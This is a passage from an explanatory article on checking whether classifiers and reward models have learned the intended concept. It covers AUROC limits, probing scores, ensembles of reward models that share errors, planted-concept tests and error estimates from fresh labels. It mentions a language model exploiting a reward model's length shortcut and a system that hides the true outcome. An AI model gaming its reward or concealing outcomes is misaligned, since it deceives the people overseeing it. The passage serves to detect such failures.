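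A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee containment when containment is defined by error. A classifier that gives every real success a score of 0.9 and every false one 0.8 has a perfect AUROC, but with the usual cutoff of 0.5, it labels every false success as real.

The scores also depend on details of training. Daniels and colleagues got 0.961 for probing on the stories, whereas Roger and colleagues had reported 0.86 for the same method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the starting network explain the gap, and they warn against comparing the two results directly. They used language models with only 350 million and one billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems.

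### Reward models that make the same mistake

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that are rated highly by a reward model, another network that predicts how much people would like an answer. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, such as rating long answers highly, the language model will learn to exploit it. Daniels and colleagues note that researchers have used ensembles of reward models to limit this problem.

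A cautious way to combine an ensemble of reward models is to use the lowest score that any of them gives. This works if at least one model gives a bad answer a low score. For example, if three models give a padded answer 8, 9 and 8 points and a better, shorter answer 7, 7 and 6, the lowest scores are 8 and 6, so the padded answer wins. The models nearly agree because they all reward length, and the ensemble doesn't include the hypothesis that would penalise padding.

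Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this kind of shared error in ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even with separate pretraining, all members shared some errors. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned what people want, particularly if they started from the same pretrained network.

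### What practitioners can check

One way to test the search is to hide a known concept in the practitioner's own data. Without telling the person who runs the search, a colleague adds a feature that always matches the label in the source data but not in the target data, then measures whether any classifier the search finds has learned it. Some of the hidden concepts should be combinations, such as "both features are present", because two single-feature classifiers can miss those.

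If a colleague plants 20 concepts and the search finds them all, the practitioner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of concepts of that kind, assuming the 20 are a random sample. This result doesn't give the chance of finding the intended concept, because that concept may be harder to learn than any a colleague thinks to plant.

A more direct check uses fresh target labels. Labels on disputed inputs, where the hypotheses disagree, help to choose among them but can't reveal an error that every hypothesis makes. For that, the practitioner also needs a random sample of undisputed inputs, where all the hypotheses agree. The chosen hypothesis's target error is

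(disputed share × error on disputed inputs) + (undisputed share × error on undisputed inputs).

If 10% of inputs are disputed, and the error rate is 5% on those and 20% on the rest, the total error is 0.005 + 0.18 = 0.185, or 18.5%. Checking only the disputed inputs would suggest an error of 5%. To avoid an optimistic estimate, the labels used to measure error should be separate from those used to choose the hypothesis.

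About 300 correct labels on randomly chosen undisputed inputs give 95% confidence that the error rate on such inputs is below 1%. But a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. In some tasks, people can't supply reliable labels at all, such as when a system has hidden the true outcome.

Without labels, a practitioner can use a critic to bound the chosen classifier's target error. Marchant and colleagues also tested critics on target data altered to make such bounds fail. Of the losses they tried, theirs found the largest disagreement in 87.5% of cases when no data was altered, and in every case when half was. But all of these losses may still underestimate the classifier's disagreement with the intended concept.

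Practitioners can also repeat the search with different architectures and pretraining, since Benoit and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the network and on the mix rate. If a new network yields a hypothesis that does better on fresh target labels, the original set was missing a useful hypothesis. Finding nothing new doesn't show that the set was complete, because the networks may share a bias. This is especially likely when they were trained on the same photographs or text, even if their architectures differ.
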